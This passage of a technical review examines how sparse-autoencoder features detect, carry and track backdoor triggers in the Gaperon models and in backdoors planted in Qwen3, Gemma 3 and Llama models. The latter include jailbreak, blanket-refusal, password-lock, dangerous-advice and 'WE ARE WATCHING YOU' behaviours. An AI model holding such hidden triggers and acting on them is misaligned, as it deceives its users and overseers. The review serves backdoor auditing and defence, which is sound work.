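and the model without any removal is exactly the original model. There would be no need for a validity rule, and researchers could test the two SAEs that lost the trigger on reconstruction. If their detectors then failed to suppress French, the signal would probably lie in the error, outside the features. Antoun and colleagues already used a version of this calculation that keeps the error, but only to estimate the features' effects from gradients. The ablations discard it.

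The ablations also lack a control like the one Hoang and colleagues used, which removed the same number of other, similarly active features. If the model still produced French without those features, the effect would be specific to the trigger features. Features drawn at random from the whole SAE dictionary would be too weak a control, since most would be inactive on the prompt and removing them would change nothing.

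Finally, an editor needs to know how the removal affects ordinary French, because Lasnier and colleagues warn that ablating components shared with normal language could damage the model's general abilities. The risk should be small for a detector like feature 11807, because zeroing an inactive feature has no effect and, by the earlier estimate, this one fires on only about 10 tokens in 100 million of ordinary text. Removing the lower-ranked candidates could do more harm, since a feature can make the list while firing on up to 2 in every 1,000 ordinary tokens.

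Most of the damage would probably come from the SAE's reconstruction error. The published procedure replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction on every token, whether or not a trigger is present, so the error would affect all the model's text. Subtracting only the chosen features would avoid most of that damage. Measuring perplexity on French documents, English documents and translation requests under each version of the edit would show how much French the model loses along with its backdoor.

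## Adding features to prompts without the trigger

Removing a feature shows whether the triggered behaviour depends on it. To test whether a feature can also produce the behaviour, Antoun and colleagues added its decoder direction to English prompts without the trigger and counted how often the model switched language. The two tests often gave opposite results.

### The steering test

For a feature j, the steering test replaces the activation x at one site with

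x′ = x + α m_j d_j

Here d_j is the decoder direction, α is the steering strength and m_j is an estimate of the feature's highest activation on prompts without the trigger, so α = 1 adds the feature at about that level. Antoun and colleagues tried strengths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 on each candidate from the F1 ranking. Each SAE had up to ten candidates, and so up to 40 trials, of which they report the best.

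They used the same 100 English texts as in the ablation test, without the trigger, and identified the language of the continuations in the same way. The steering rate is the share of continuations in the target language.

Unlike ablation, steering keeps the original activation, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. It therefore needs no validity rule and works even with SAEs whose reconstructions lose the trigger signal.

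In one published example, the prompt was about remote due diligence. The steered model finished the English sentence with "surmount" and then began a new one in French with "Cet article explore", staying on topic. fastText labelled the whole continuation French. A high steering rate can therefore include continuations that start in English.

### French is easier to induce than German

The table gives the best steering rate and the largest valid ablation drop for the JumpReLU SAEs trained on single layers. The two figures in a row can come from different SAEs.

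| Model and layer | SAE training data | Target | Best steering rate | Largest valid drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, 15 | Ordinary | French | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| 8B, 15 | Enriched | French | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 8B, 26 | Ordinary | French | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 8B, 26 | Enriched | French | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 8B, 15 | Ordinary | German | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 8B, 15 | Enriched | German | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| 8B, 26 | Ordinary | German | 0.00 | 0.62 |
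| 8B, 26 | Enriched | German | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| 1B, 8 | Ordinary | French | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 1B, 12 | Ordinary | French | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 1B, 8 | Ordinary | German | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 1B, 12 | Ordinary | German | 0.04 | 0.86 |

Taking the best of many trials hardly matters for a rate of 0.89, whose 95 per cent interval runs from 0.81 to 0.94. It matters more for rates of a few per cent, which could be due to chance. A true rate of nearly 4 per cent could produce no successes in 100 prompts, so a rate of 0.00 doesn't prove complete failure.

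The rate of 0.89 comes from a residual-stream SAE with the smaller dictionary, which also gave the largest French drop. The SAE with the wider dictionary, trained on the same layer and data with the same sparsity setting, reached only 0.04, even though removing its candidates lowered the French rate by 61 points. Attention and MLP features at this layer never got above 0.02 for French, and neither did the Matryoshka SAEs at any site.

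Antoun and colleagues also tested the residual stream layer by layer, with SAEs trained on the enriched mixture. The highest French steering rate was 0.54 in the 8B model, at layer 22, and 0.26 in the 1B model, at layer 11. The German rate never exceeded 0.01 in either model.

The peak at layer 22 probably isn't a good guide to where steering works best. All the layer-wise SAEs for the 8B model use the wider dictionary and the sparsity setting that reached only 0.04 at layer 15. A smaller dictionary did more than twenty times better at that layer, and it might have done better at other layers too.

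### Suppression without induction, and the reverse

Antoun and colleagues conclude that suppressing the backdoor behaviour is easier than inducing it. The German results at layer 15 show this most clearly. With enriched SAEs, removing features eliminated German in two of the runs, but adding them produced no German.

The German trigger might send two signals, one to stop writing English and another to choose German. If German output requires both, removing either signal stops it, but adding only one doesn't produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same asymmetry in patching.

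Feature 11807, the best detector of both triggers in the smaller dictionary, could be part of a shared signal to switch from English to another language. If it was also the feature that steered prompts to French at 0.89, the German result of 0.00 from the same SAE would make sense, because a model given only that signal would probably switch to French, which makes up at least a quarter of its training text. But Antoun and colleagues don't say which feature produced the 0.89, and another feature in that SAE is at least as likely to have done so.

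The two tests are also unequal, because ablation removes up to ten features together, each at the strength it had on the triggered prompt, while steering adds one feature at a time, at a strength that depends on prompts without the trigger. A closer counterpart to the ablation would add all the candidate features at once, in the proportions that the trigger produces. If that also failed to produce German, the conclusion that German is hard to induce would be much better supported.

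With SAEs trained on the ordinary mixture, the pattern is often reversed. At layer 8 of the 1B model, adding the best feature switched 98 per cent of prompts to French, but the largest valid drop from removing features was 0.05 across the whole group. That feature's SAE therefore either failed the validity rule, in which case it is unknown whether its candidate features are necessary for the backdoor, or passed, in which case removing them made almost no difference and the backdoor can work without them.

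The layer-wise SAE for the same layer gave the opposite result. Its training data was enriched with triggers, and removing its candidate features lowered the French rate by at least 0.8, while steering with them produced a rate of at most 0.04. The comparison is uneven because the 0.98 is the best result from a large sweep, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it fully. The trigger depends on a signal in layer 8, and steering along a direction in the same layer can also produce French. The SAEs found one or the other depending on how often the trigger appeared in their training data.

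### A possible bias in the steering strength

The scaling factor m_j could explain part of this pattern. Researchers often scale steering by a feature's maximum activation. For example, *Easily Evaluate SAE-Steered Models with EleutherAI*, a how-to post, adds a feature for dogs to Gemma-2-2B at 240, about twice the feature's maximum observed activation of 125.39. This scaling works if the text used to find the maximum includes dogs.

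Antoun and colleagues computed m_j, the maximum activation of feature j, over prompts without the trigger. If a feature fires only on the trigger, m_j is zero, and so is the added vector α m_j d_j at every strength α. Adding the feature would then have no effect, and the test would record a failure.

A near-perfect detector has a milder version of the problem. Let t_j be the feature's typical activation at the last trigger position. The strength of the edit relative to the trigger's own effect is

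Relative strength = α m_j / t_j

Suppose two features have the same decoder direction and both have an activation of 40 on the trigger, but their maximum activations on ordinary text are 20 and 0.5. At the highest setting, α = 4, the edit adds the first feature at 80, twice its activation on the trigger, and the second at 2, only 5 per cent of its activation on the trigger. Adding the first might switch every prompt to French while adding the second appears to have no effect, even though their directions are identical.

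The estimate of m_j also depends on the size of the sample. By the earlier estimate, feature 11807 fires on about 10 in every 100 million tokens of ordinary text. It would most likely never fire in a sample of a million tokens, so its estimated maximum would be zero.

The two layer-15 SAEs that suppressed French fit this explanation. The one that steered at 0.89 contains feature 11807, but also feature 16568, which fires on every French-triggered prompt and on roughly 5,300 tokens in 100 million of other text, so its m_j would be more realistic. The SAE that steered at 0.04 has only one French detector with an F1 above 0.5, and that feature has only about 20 false alarms. A wider dictionary may have room for purer trigger features, which this test would add too weakly to matter.

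The failed runs also look as if the edit did nothing. Most of the attention and MLP SAEs at layer 15 have a best French rate of exactly 0.01, and all of them have a German rate of exactly 0.00. If the model generated text without random sampling, as in the ablation test, an edit of zero strength would leave its normal continuations unchanged. One continuation that fastText mislabels as French would then give a rate of 0.01 every time.

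Some attention features count against this explanation. Feature 11435 and its counterpart in another SAE each have more than 15,000 false alarms in 100 million tokens, so their m_j is unlikely to be zero, yet steering in those SAEs reached only 0.01 and 0.02. These features may activate only very weakly in their false alarms. Or attention features at layer 15 may not control the language, as the ablation results suggest.

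The released material doesn't settle the question, because almanach's release page lists SAE weights, configuration files and a manifest for the 8B model, but no steering code. The code may replace a zero maximum with some default, in which case the experiment did test pure detectors. If it doesn't, their low steering rates are no evidence of whether they can produce the behaviour.

Anyone with the SAEs could check this by scaling each feature by t_j instead of m_j, provided the trigger is known. The output-score test in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* also avoids the problem, because it sets the strength from the highest activation of any feature on the prompt. Reporting m_j for each candidate and how many of the 100 continuations changed at all would help too, and would require no new runs.

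### SAEs trained without trigger text

Antoun and colleagues also trained SAEs on the Gaperon mixture with the triggers removed, to approximate an audit in which nobody knows the trigger. The language model still had its backdoors. The approximation applied only to the SAEs' training, because the researchers used triggered prompts to choose the candidate features.

These SAEs still learned features that respond to the triggers. At layer 15, the best French detector was in attention, with an F1 of 0.82, and the best German detector was in the MLP, with an F1 of 0.91. More surprisingly, steering with one residual-stream feature switched 91 per cent of prompts to French, and steering with another switched 93 per cent to German.

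| SAE training data, 8B layer 15 | Best French steering | Best German steering | Largest German drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger text | 0.91 | 0.93 | Not valid in the run that steered |
| Ordinary, about 0.02% triggered | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Enriched, about 1% triggered | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

As the share of triggered text rises, German steering falls from 0.93 to nothing, and French steering barely changes.

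The SAEs that worked well for steering couldn't be used for ablation, because replacing the original activations with their reconstructions lowered the triggered French rate to 0.16 and the German rate to 0 even with no features removed. These SAEs were trained without the trigger, so they apparently left most of its signal in the reconstruction error.

This is good evidence that a feature can produce a language even when the trigger doesn't work through that feature. If the German trigger worked by strongly activating the 0.93 feature, the reconstruction would have kept that contribution and some German should have survived, but none did. The argument isn't conclusive, because the reconstruction may also have damaged something else that the switch needs. Still, the simplest reading is that the trigger acts mainly through a part of the activation that this feature doesn't cover.

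A model could also plausibly have several internal routes to French. Gaperon writes French without the trigger when it is given a French passage or a translation request, and Lasnier and colleagues found only a partial overlap between the attention heads involved in the trigger and those involved in ordinary French. Steering could imitate one of these ordinary cues and bypass the trigger's route completely.

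Antoun and colleagues treat a feature as a candidate for the trigger mechanism if it detects the trigger and either ablation or steering works. The steering criterion is too lenient, because a feature could respond to the trigger and be capable of producing French, yet contribute too little on triggered prompts to matter. A useful control would be to steer with features for ordinary French that never respond to the trigger. If many of them also reached 0.9, successful steering would be weak evidence that a feature is connected with the backdoor.

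The same gap is a problem for an auditor trying to work backwards from the behaviour to its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this by learning steering vectors that produce a backdoor's behaviour and comparing them with SAE features. Their best method reliably recovered the trigger in toy settings, but none of their methods worked in realistic ones.

### Removing ordinary features at layer 26

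The results differed at layer 26, where the trigger-free SAEs detected the French trigger poorly (best F1 of 0.17), but some of their reconstructions preserved the switch well enough for a valid ablation. Removing residual-stream candidates lowered the French rate from 0.75 to 0.39 and the German rate from 0.92 to 0.39.

For French, that drop of 0.36 is six times the best result from the trigger-exposed SAEs at this layer. For German, the drop of 0.53 is somewhat smaller than theirs. These features developed without trigger text, so they must represent something that also occurs in ordinary documents. The trigger therefore seems to depend partly, by layer 26, on features the model uses for other purposes.

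This qualifies the idea that the signal is hidden from the model's ordinary language processing. Kulumba and colleagues' probes still classified triggered prompts as English at about this depth. The relevant features may not represent French itself, which would explain why a French-English probe did not detect them. They might instead represent something such as an expected change of language or a break in the text. Examining the ordinary passages that activate them would help determine what they represent.

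Because these features also fire on ordinary text, removing them is riskier than removing a pure trigger detector.

### Why German steering fails

Antoun and colleagues attribute the weak German steering to the scarcity of German in the models' training data. They argue that one added direction is enough to start French output because the models are well trained in French, whereas German needs more than one.

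The trigger-free result of 0.93 shows that this explanation is incomplete. Adding one direction at the same layer made the same model, with the same small amount of German in its training, produce German almost every time. Even the 1B model reached 0.24 with an SAE trained on the ordinary mixture, well above the 0.01 of the layer-wise runs.

The difference between these runs was the SAE, and two effects of its training could explain the result. One is the scaling problem. A German feature learned only from ordinary text would normally fire on ordinary text, so m_j would be large enough for a proper test. An SAE trained on many triggers can learn a feature that fires only on the trigger, and the test would then add that feature at close to zero strength.

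The other is the choice of candidates. An SAE without a dedicated trigger feature has to represent the trigger with the closest feature it has, which might be one for German text or for a switch into German. That feature would fire on triggered prompts and could become a candidate. Once an SAE has a dedicated trigger feature, the broader one may stop firing on the trigger, as the feature for female words stopped firing on "Lily" in the Matryoshka work. The broader feature would then drop out of the F1 ranking, and Antoun and colleagues would not have steered with it, even if it was still in the dictionary.

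A test could separate these explanations. If rescaling the existing German candidates by t_j makes them work, the strength was the problem. If it doesn't, but some feature outside the candidate list produces German, the F1 ranking missed that feature. Scarce training data would be the leading explanation only if neither rescaling nor searching outside the list worked in the enriched SAEs, and even then the 0.93 would need explaining.

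The scarcity of German text probably still matters indirectly. It may make French the default when a feature only pushes the model away from English, and it gives an SAE fewer examples to learn German features from. Antoun and colleagues acknowledge that better SAEs, other selection rules or steering at several sites could change the German result.

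## Assigning features to detection, propagation and tracking

Removing a feature often gives the opposite result from adding it, but Antoun and colleagues treat success in either test as evidence that the feature controls the behaviour. They conclude that the backdoor decomposes into separate features for detecting the trigger, carrying its effect through the residual stream and tracking the language the model has already chosen.

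The rule can't distinguish all three roles by itself, because a tracking feature fails the same intervention tests as a pure detector. The table below lists the two interventions separately and adds the feature's position in the network.

| Fires on the trigger | Removal stops the behaviour | Addition produces it | Place in the network | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Before the output forms | Detector only |
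| Yes | Yes | Yes or no | Residual stream, between recognition and output | Propagation feature |
| Yes or no | No, or no valid test | Yes | Any | Control feature, with no proven link to the trigger |
| Yes, and when the behaviour occurs without the trigger | No | No | After the output forms | Tracking feature |
| Yes | No valid test | No | Any | Undecided |

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) gives a formal reason for the separate columns. In its idealised model, the effects of patching a component in and of removing it depend on different quantities, and neither effect bounds the other.

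Here are four cases from the 8B model. The steering rate is the best that any candidate in the run achieved.

| Feature or run | F1 | Rate before → after removal | Steering rate | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention feature 62731, layer 15 | 1.000 | French 0.97 → 1.00, German 0.93 → 0.96 | French 0.01, German 0.00 | Detector only |
| Residual stream, layer 15, smaller dictionary | 0.999 | French 0.82 → 0.03, German 0.92 → 0.00 | French 0.89, German 0.00 | Propagation |
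| Residual-stream feature, layer 15, SAE trained without triggers | Not published | No valid test | French 0.91 | Control, link to trigger unproven |
| Residual stream, layer 31, three features | 0.323 at best | French 0.71 → 0.77 | French 0.03 | Tracking |

The removal test is the main evidence for the attention feature's role. The steering result is weaker evidence, because the test may have added a detector this pure at almost zero strength. The residual-stream run counts as propagation because layer 15 lies between the layers that gather the trigger and the MLP that turns it into French, and removal works for both languages.

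The feature from the trigger-free SAE can produce French, but the trigger seems to act mostly through something else. It makes sense to name a feature like this after what it does when added. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found features labelled as firing on text in which an AI says it isn't human or has no feelings. Steering with them produced a contemplative voice in one model and a collective "we" in another.

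The two layer-15 residual-stream SAEs that lost the trigger signal belong in the last row of the decision table. Under the original rule, their perfect detectors count as detectors without control, but the evidence doesn't establish that they lack control.

### The features at layer 31

The layer-31 SAE reads the residual stream after the last MLP. Only a normalisation and the linear map to the logits remain, so no later layer can respond to a trigger signal.

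Three features passed the F1 threshold for French. The best, feature 14007, has a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.19, and the tokens it promotes most are mostly very common French words, such as articles and prepositions. Adding any of the three, at any strength, produced French in at most 3 per cent of continuations. Removing all three did not reduce the French rate, which was 0.71 before and 0.77 after.

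The edits had little effect in the published examples. Steering at layer 15 had switched the continuation of the prompt about remote due diligence to French, but with steering at layer 31 it stayed in English. When the prompt contained the trigger, removing the three features left the French continuation unchanged.

Antoun and colleagues infer that the trigger signal has by this point become an ordinary state of French output, and that the three features are signs of the final choice. The circuit study by Kulumba and colleagues supports this, as it found that the last layer processes triggered and natural French similarly. The scaling factor is also a less likely explanation for the steering failure here, because these features fire on text without the trigger.

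Feature 14007's scores imply about 20,000 false alarms on the control texts, and the interpretation depends on which tokens Antoun and colleagues counted. If they counted every token, the controls would contain at least 24 million French tokens and the feature would fire on fewer than one in a thousand of them, so it can't be a general marker of French. It might instead mark something rarer, such as the point where English text gives way to French. If they counted only the last token of each text, there were 110,000 negatives, and 20,000 false alarms is roughly what a feature for "French comes next" should produce. The tracking label fits the second count better.

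These three features are also only a small part of layer 31. Something else in the final vector must determine the language, perhaps common French features that the F1 ranking excludes. Removing the three rarer features would leave those in place. Removing the common ones too might well stop the triggered French, but it would probably stop the model from writing French at all.

### Why attribution calls them drivers

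Antoun and colleagues also estimated the features' effects from gradients. They compute

M = sum of the French indicator logits − sum of the English indicator logits

A_j = h_j × ∂M/∂h_j

at the final position of the prompt. By the first-order formula, removing feature j should change M by about −A_j. The English indicators are "the", "and", "is", "are", "was" and "have". The French ones are the first two tokens of reference French continuations, with duplicates removed and at most 20 kept. Unlike the ablations, this calculation keeps the SAE's error.

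They ran 50 French-triggered prompts through the residual-stream SAE at each layer and ranked the features by the absolute value of A_j. A candidate is a "driver" if it ranks in the top 20 on at least half the prompts, and a "passenger" otherwise.

| Model | Layers | Candidates | Drivers | Passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 15 | 50 | 42 | 8 |
| 8B | 31 | 80 | 63 | 17 |
| Both | 46 | 130 | 105 | 25 |

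Of the candidates, 81 per cent are labelled drivers, including all three layer-31 features, which ranked in the top 20 on 92, 92 and 68 per cent of prompts. Antoun and colleagues use these layer-31 results to warn against treating attribution as proof of control, and they say that the labels describe only the ranking. The name "driver" still wrongly suggests that a feature has been shown to control the behaviour.

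When few features are active, an active feature can easily rank in the top 20. Feature 14007 fires on 95 per cent of triggered prompts and ranks in the top 20 on 92 per cent, so it ranks there almost every time it fires. For SAEs this sparse, "driver" may mean little more than "active on at least half the prompts". The ranking also ignores the sign of A_j, so a feature that pushes the model towards English can count as a driver.

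The choice of M also matters, because M is the sum of as many as 20 French logits minus the sum of only six English ones. A feature that raises every logit in the vocabulary by 1 leaves all the probabilities unchanged, yet with the full 20 French tokens it raises M by 20 − 6 = 14. Kulumba and colleagues avoided this by comparing the average logits of the two sets. M also covers only the next token, whereas the ablation test identifies the language of up to 64 tokens. Feature 14007 could raise the logits of French stopwords, and so contribute to M, without controlling whether the text is French.

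The gradient is probably not the problem at layer 31. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error in such estimates to nonlinear processing after the edited component, and at layer 31 the only such processing left is the final normalisation. The error could be larger at layer 15, where half the network is still ahead. Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five most important attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B for each of three tasks. It averaged about 20 per cent of the range of true effects on two tasks and 53 per cent on the third.

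They also propose a check that doesn't require running the exact intervention. If δ is the change to the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, then

Reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |first-order estimate|)

The numerator measures how sharply M curves along the edit. A score near 1 means the curvature could cancel the estimate or double it. In one small model, flagging scores above 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, although only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates had errors that large.

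Good evidence also supports gradients. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared them with scores based on when features fire, across four pairs of language models and SAEs. When removing a single feature had any effect, the gradient predicted the effect's sign in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for a linear probe. Features chosen by attribution also had larger effects on new prompts than features chosen by correlation. The gradient estimates held when the researchers steered at about a feature's maximum activation, but failed for most features at five times that level. The researchers add that attribution doesn't show whether a feature is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour.

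For the Gaperon features, then, attribution could be a better way than F1 to choose what to remove, provided the analyst looks at the size of the effect and ignores the rank. With M redefined as a difference of averages, a useful figure for a set S would be

Share of the switch = sum of A_j over S / (M with the trigger − M without it)

If the three layer-31 features had a 5 per cent share, they could top the ranking on every prompt, but removing them would still be unlikely to bring back English.

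### Features shared by both triggers

The French and German triggers have no words in common, so a feature that responds to both probably represents something more general than either phrase. Antoun and colleagues looked for such features in the layer-by-layer residual-stream SAEs. They counted a feature as shared if it had an F1 of at least 0.8 for each trigger.

The 1B model had no shared features in any of its 10 eligible layers. The 8B model had some in 13 of 27, with a mean Jaccard index of 0.370, but it is unclear whether this mean covers all 27 layers or only those 13. If it covers all 27, the 14 layers without shared features contribute zero, so the other 13 must average about 0.77, and the two lists are largely the same in those layers. If it covers only the 13, about one in three features in the combined lists is shared there.

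Antoun and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to scale, but with only two models, other explanations are hard to exclude. Their method compares features by index, so it would not detect that two separate features in the 1B model point in nearly the same direction. The German signal in that model also reaches the final trigger token much later than the French one, which could separate the two signals in the earlier layers for reasons unrelated to size.

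Because the control texts contain neither trigger, a feature such as 11807 loses nothing in the French analysis for firing on the German phrase. Only a comparison of the two analyses shows whether a detector is specific to one trigger. The published lists for layer 15 include every feature with an F1 above 0.5, or the best one if none reaches that level:

| Site at layer 15 | SAEs with a detector common to both triggers | Common detectors |
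|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1 of 4 | 62731 |
| MLP | 0 of 4 | None |
| Residual stream | 4 of 4 | 11807, 22805, 110799, 128087 |

The MLP detectors distinguish the triggers. Feature 11679, for example, has a perfect score for French but is missing from the German list, so its German F1 is at most 0.5. Because it has almost no false alarms, its F1 is about 2 × recall / (1 + recall), so it must miss roughly two thirds or more of the German-triggered prompts.

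At the same layer, each MLP feature responds to one trigger phrase, while the main residual-stream features respond to both. This is consistent with the model detecting each trigger separately and then setting a shared signal to leave English. Hoang and colleagues would call such a signal pointer-like, their term for features that support an operation, such as copying, whose content comes from elsewhere in the prompt.

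The content here is the choice of language, which the firing of feature 11807 doesn't identify because it fires on both triggers. With that feature's SAE in place, each trigger still usually produced its own language, so the choice must be preserved somewhere. It could be in the strength of feature 11807, in the earlier trigger tokens or in another feature. Feature 16568 may carry it for French, since its absence from the German list implies that it doesn't fire on roughly 30 per cent or more of the German-triggered prompts. In the wider dictionary, feature 110799 detects both triggers and feature 21403 appears only on the German list.

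The shared feature could also be an artifact of the SAE. With a limited number of features, the SAE might use one for two rare Latin phrases because their activations look similar, regardless of how the model uses them. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) instead selects features by how much their activations shift between a clean model and a backdoored one on the same triggered prompts. For Gaperon, a more direct test would be to remove feature 11807 alone and see whether both switches fail.

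### Separate roles or separate features

Antoun and colleagues have good evidence that a feature can detect the trigger without controlling the output. Their stronger claim, that different features perform detection, propagation and tracking, goes beyond that evidence. The detection-only features come from attention and MLP SAEs at layer 15, the propagation features from residual-stream SAEs at the same layer, and the tracking features from a residual-stream SAE at layer 31. Antoun and colleagues don't show all three kinds of feature in any single SAE, so the roles differ mainly by site and layer.

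In the layer-15 residual stream, one feature may well both detect the trigger and carry its effect. In the smaller SAE, one unnamed candidate accounts for most of the drop in French. Only features 11807 and 16568 have a French F1 above 0.5 in that SAE, and both fire on every French-triggered prompt. If either is responsible for the drop, that feature does both jobs. This would be unsurprising, because a feature that carries the signal of a rare trigger has to fire when the trigger is present and would probably not fire otherwise.

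Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat each feature as a pair of vectors. Detection depends on the encoder vector, which determines when the feature fires, and control depends on the decoder vector, which determines what the feature adds. A feature can therefore detect the trigger, control the behaviour, do both or do neither.

They also found that, in Llama-3.1-8B, features whose encoder vectors match a coherent group of input tokens are very common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the network. The share of features whose decoder vectors promote a coherent group of output tokens rises from near zero to over half at the last layer. The French stopwords promoted at layer 31 may therefore partly reflect how late the layer is, which makes them weaker evidence of a special tracking role.

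The features that detect the trigger but don't control the behaviour raise the opposite possibility, that two features are the same signal at two places in the model. If the layer-15 MLP adds only a little to that signal, an MLP feature and a residual-stream feature could have almost the same decoder direction even though removing them has different effects. Anyone with the released SAEs could check the cosine similarity between features 11679 and 11807 without running the model. A value near 1 would mean that the features' locations explain the difference in control, while a value near 0 would favour separate signals. Attention features would have to go through the output projection before being compared this way.

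Showing that one feature passes the signal to another requires an experiment across layers. An analyst could remove feature 11807 at layer 15 and record which trigger features in later SAEs stop firing. If removing 11807 stops both feature 14007 and the French output, but removing 14007 doesn't stop the French, then 14007 is downstream of the choice and the tracking label has direct support. Existing results show only that the French continues when 14007 is removed.

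The layer-by-layer SAEs make this laborious because each was trained separately, so nothing links a feature in one to its counterpart in the next. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) lists crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders among the methods that go beyond reconstructing each layer independently, and its own method learns to predict the next layer's active features from the current layer's. Such a tool, if trained on Gaperon, could show whether the trigger signal at layers 15 and 22 is one persistent feature or a chain of different ones.

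## Testing the method on other backdoors and unknown triggers

Antoun and colleagues expect other trigger-based backdoors to also have separate features for detecting the trigger and controlling the behaviour, though in different layers and with different features from those they found. Their evidence covers two models from one family, with a harmless payload and triggers that the developers published. An auditor is more likely to face a harmful payload that someone added by fine-tuning, and won't know the trigger. As of autumn 2026, no other group appears to have replicated the Gaperon experiments, so the best outside evidence comes from studies of other models and backdoors.

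### Features shared by different backdoors

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. Some of the triggers made a model obey harmful requests, refuse harmless ones or give dangerous advice. One made it print "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and another made it misjudge the sentiment of a sentence. A password-locking backdoor made the model refuse everything unless the prompt contained the password.

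The researchers planted most of these backdoors with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model with little compute by training small matrices added to its weights. They planted the sentiment backdoor in Qwen3-8B a second time with BadEdit, which changes the weights directly.

They used published residual-stream SAEs, which had presumably never seen the triggers. To find candidate features, they gave the same triggered prompts to the clean model and the backdoored one and compared the activations:

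Shift of feature j = average of (h_j in the backdoored model − h_j in the clean model)

For each backdoor, they kept the ten features with the largest shifts, up or down. This selects very different features than Gaperon's F1 ranking does. A feature that only detects the trigger phrase can have a perfect F1, but its shift is zero if it fires equally in both models.

Five features in Qwen3-8B were in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors used in the search: the jailbreak, the password lock and the "watching" message. Random sets of ten from a dictionary of about 65,000 features would almost never overlap, so this is very unlikely to be chance. But fine-tuning could explain it, because fine-tuning can change a model's style or willingness to answer on every prompt, and those changes would also appear in the shift. Comparing the two models on prompts without the trigger, or adding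 a third model fine-tuned on harmless data, would show how much of the shift depends on the trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues report neither comparison.

They then steered with each feature, subtracting a multiple of its decoder direction on triggered prompts to suppress the backdoor and adding a multiple on clean prompts to induce it. In the table, the first number in each cell is the reduction in the backdoor's success rate and the second is the rate of the target behaviour on clean prompts, both in per cent.

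| Backdoor in Qwen3-8B | F3459 | F25828 | F33881 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak (used in the search) | 98 / 58 | 89 / 2 | 98 / 44 |
| "Watching" message (used in the search) | 100 / 1 | 97 / 98 | 8 / 1 |
| Refusal | 0 / 1 | 100 / 39 | 44 / 11 |
| Dangerous advice for one country | 14 / 78 | 81 / 0 | 79 / 13 |
| Sentiment, planted by LoRA | 0 / 89 | 0 / 71 | 96 / 76 |
| Sentiment, planted by BadEdit | 22 / 10 | 5 / 13 | 42 / 30 |

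As in Gaperon, a feature that is good at inducing a backdoor is often poor at suppressing it, or the reverse. Feature F3459 induces the LoRA sentiment backdoor on 89 per cent of clean prompts but does not suppress it. Feature F25828 suppresses the refusal backdoor completely but induces it on only 39 per cent. A feature's effects can also differ between backdoors. F25828 both suppresses and induces the "watching" message, but it suppresses the dangerous advice without inducing it. A feature can therefore be called a control feature only for a particular behaviour.

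### What the steering results can support

Mahmoud and colleagues test whether a feature is necessary by suppressing it, which means subtracting a fixed amount of its direction from the activation. This test is weaker than Gaperon's ablation, which removes only what the feature contributes to the current activation. Subtracting a fixed amount changes the activation even where the feature is off, so it could cancel a refusal by pushing the model towards compliance, whether or not the trigger works through that feature.

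Strong steering can also reduce a backdoor's success rate by damaging the output, because garbled text is neither a refusal nor dangerous advice. This is unlikely to be a general explanation, because the features have different effects. F33881 nearly eliminates the jailbreak but barely affects the "watching" message, and F3459 eliminates that message but has no effect on refusals. If the steering strengths were similar, damage should have affected all three behaviours. A better control would steer with randomly chosen features, or with random directions of the same length, but the researchers don't report one.

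They do report two other baselines. One is the average difference between activations on triggered and clean prompts for a single backdoor. The other, called a defection probe, uses 50 yes-or-no questions such as "Are you a malicious model?" Its direction is the difference between the average activations for the aligned and misaligned answers.

Steering with the probe, which contains no information about any trigger, induced both versions of the sentiment backdoor on 100 per cent of clean prompts but suppressed them by only 3.8 and 1.0 per cent. Getting a model to output the attacker's sentiment label is evidently easy, so F3459's 89 per cent induction rate is weak evidence about how the trigger works. The 96 per cent suppression by F33881 is more informative, since the probe and the average-difference direction both failed to suppress the backdoor. The Gaperon SAEs trained without trigger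 text also suggest that inducing a behaviour reveals little about its trigger, because their features could produce a language that the trigger probably produced through a different mechanism.

### Strong control with moderate detection

Mahmoud and colleagues measured detection with 100 triggered prompts for each backdoor and the same prompts with the trigger removed. They scored each feature by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where 0.5 is chance. The best feature's average score ranged from 0.697 in Gemma-3-4B to 0.868 in Gemma-3-12B.

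These scores are moderate, even though the features come from a set that strongly controls behaviour in Qwen3-8B. Gaperon's layer-15 attention features, by contrast, detected the trigger almost perfectly but had no measurable control over behaviour. The F1 ranking would probably have discarded most of Mahmoud and colleagues' features because they fire on too much ordinary text.

The difference makes sense because the features came from a general-purpose SAE. Such an SAE is unlikely to learn a feature for one rare trigger, but it may well learn features for refusing or complying, which are active in many ordinary conversations. A backdoor can work by raising or lowering the activation of one of these features. The feature's activations on triggered and clean prompts will then overlap, but steering along its direction can still strongly change the output.

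Features transferred much less well to the weight-edited backdoor. The best feature's AUROC there was 0.523, close to chance, and no shared feature suppressed the backdoor by more than 42 per cent or induced it on more than 30 per cent of clean prompts. The published Qwen3-8B average of 0.822 excludes this backdoor; including it lowers the average to 0.78. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that weight editing may use partly different mechanisms, which is plausible, but they tested only one such backdoor.

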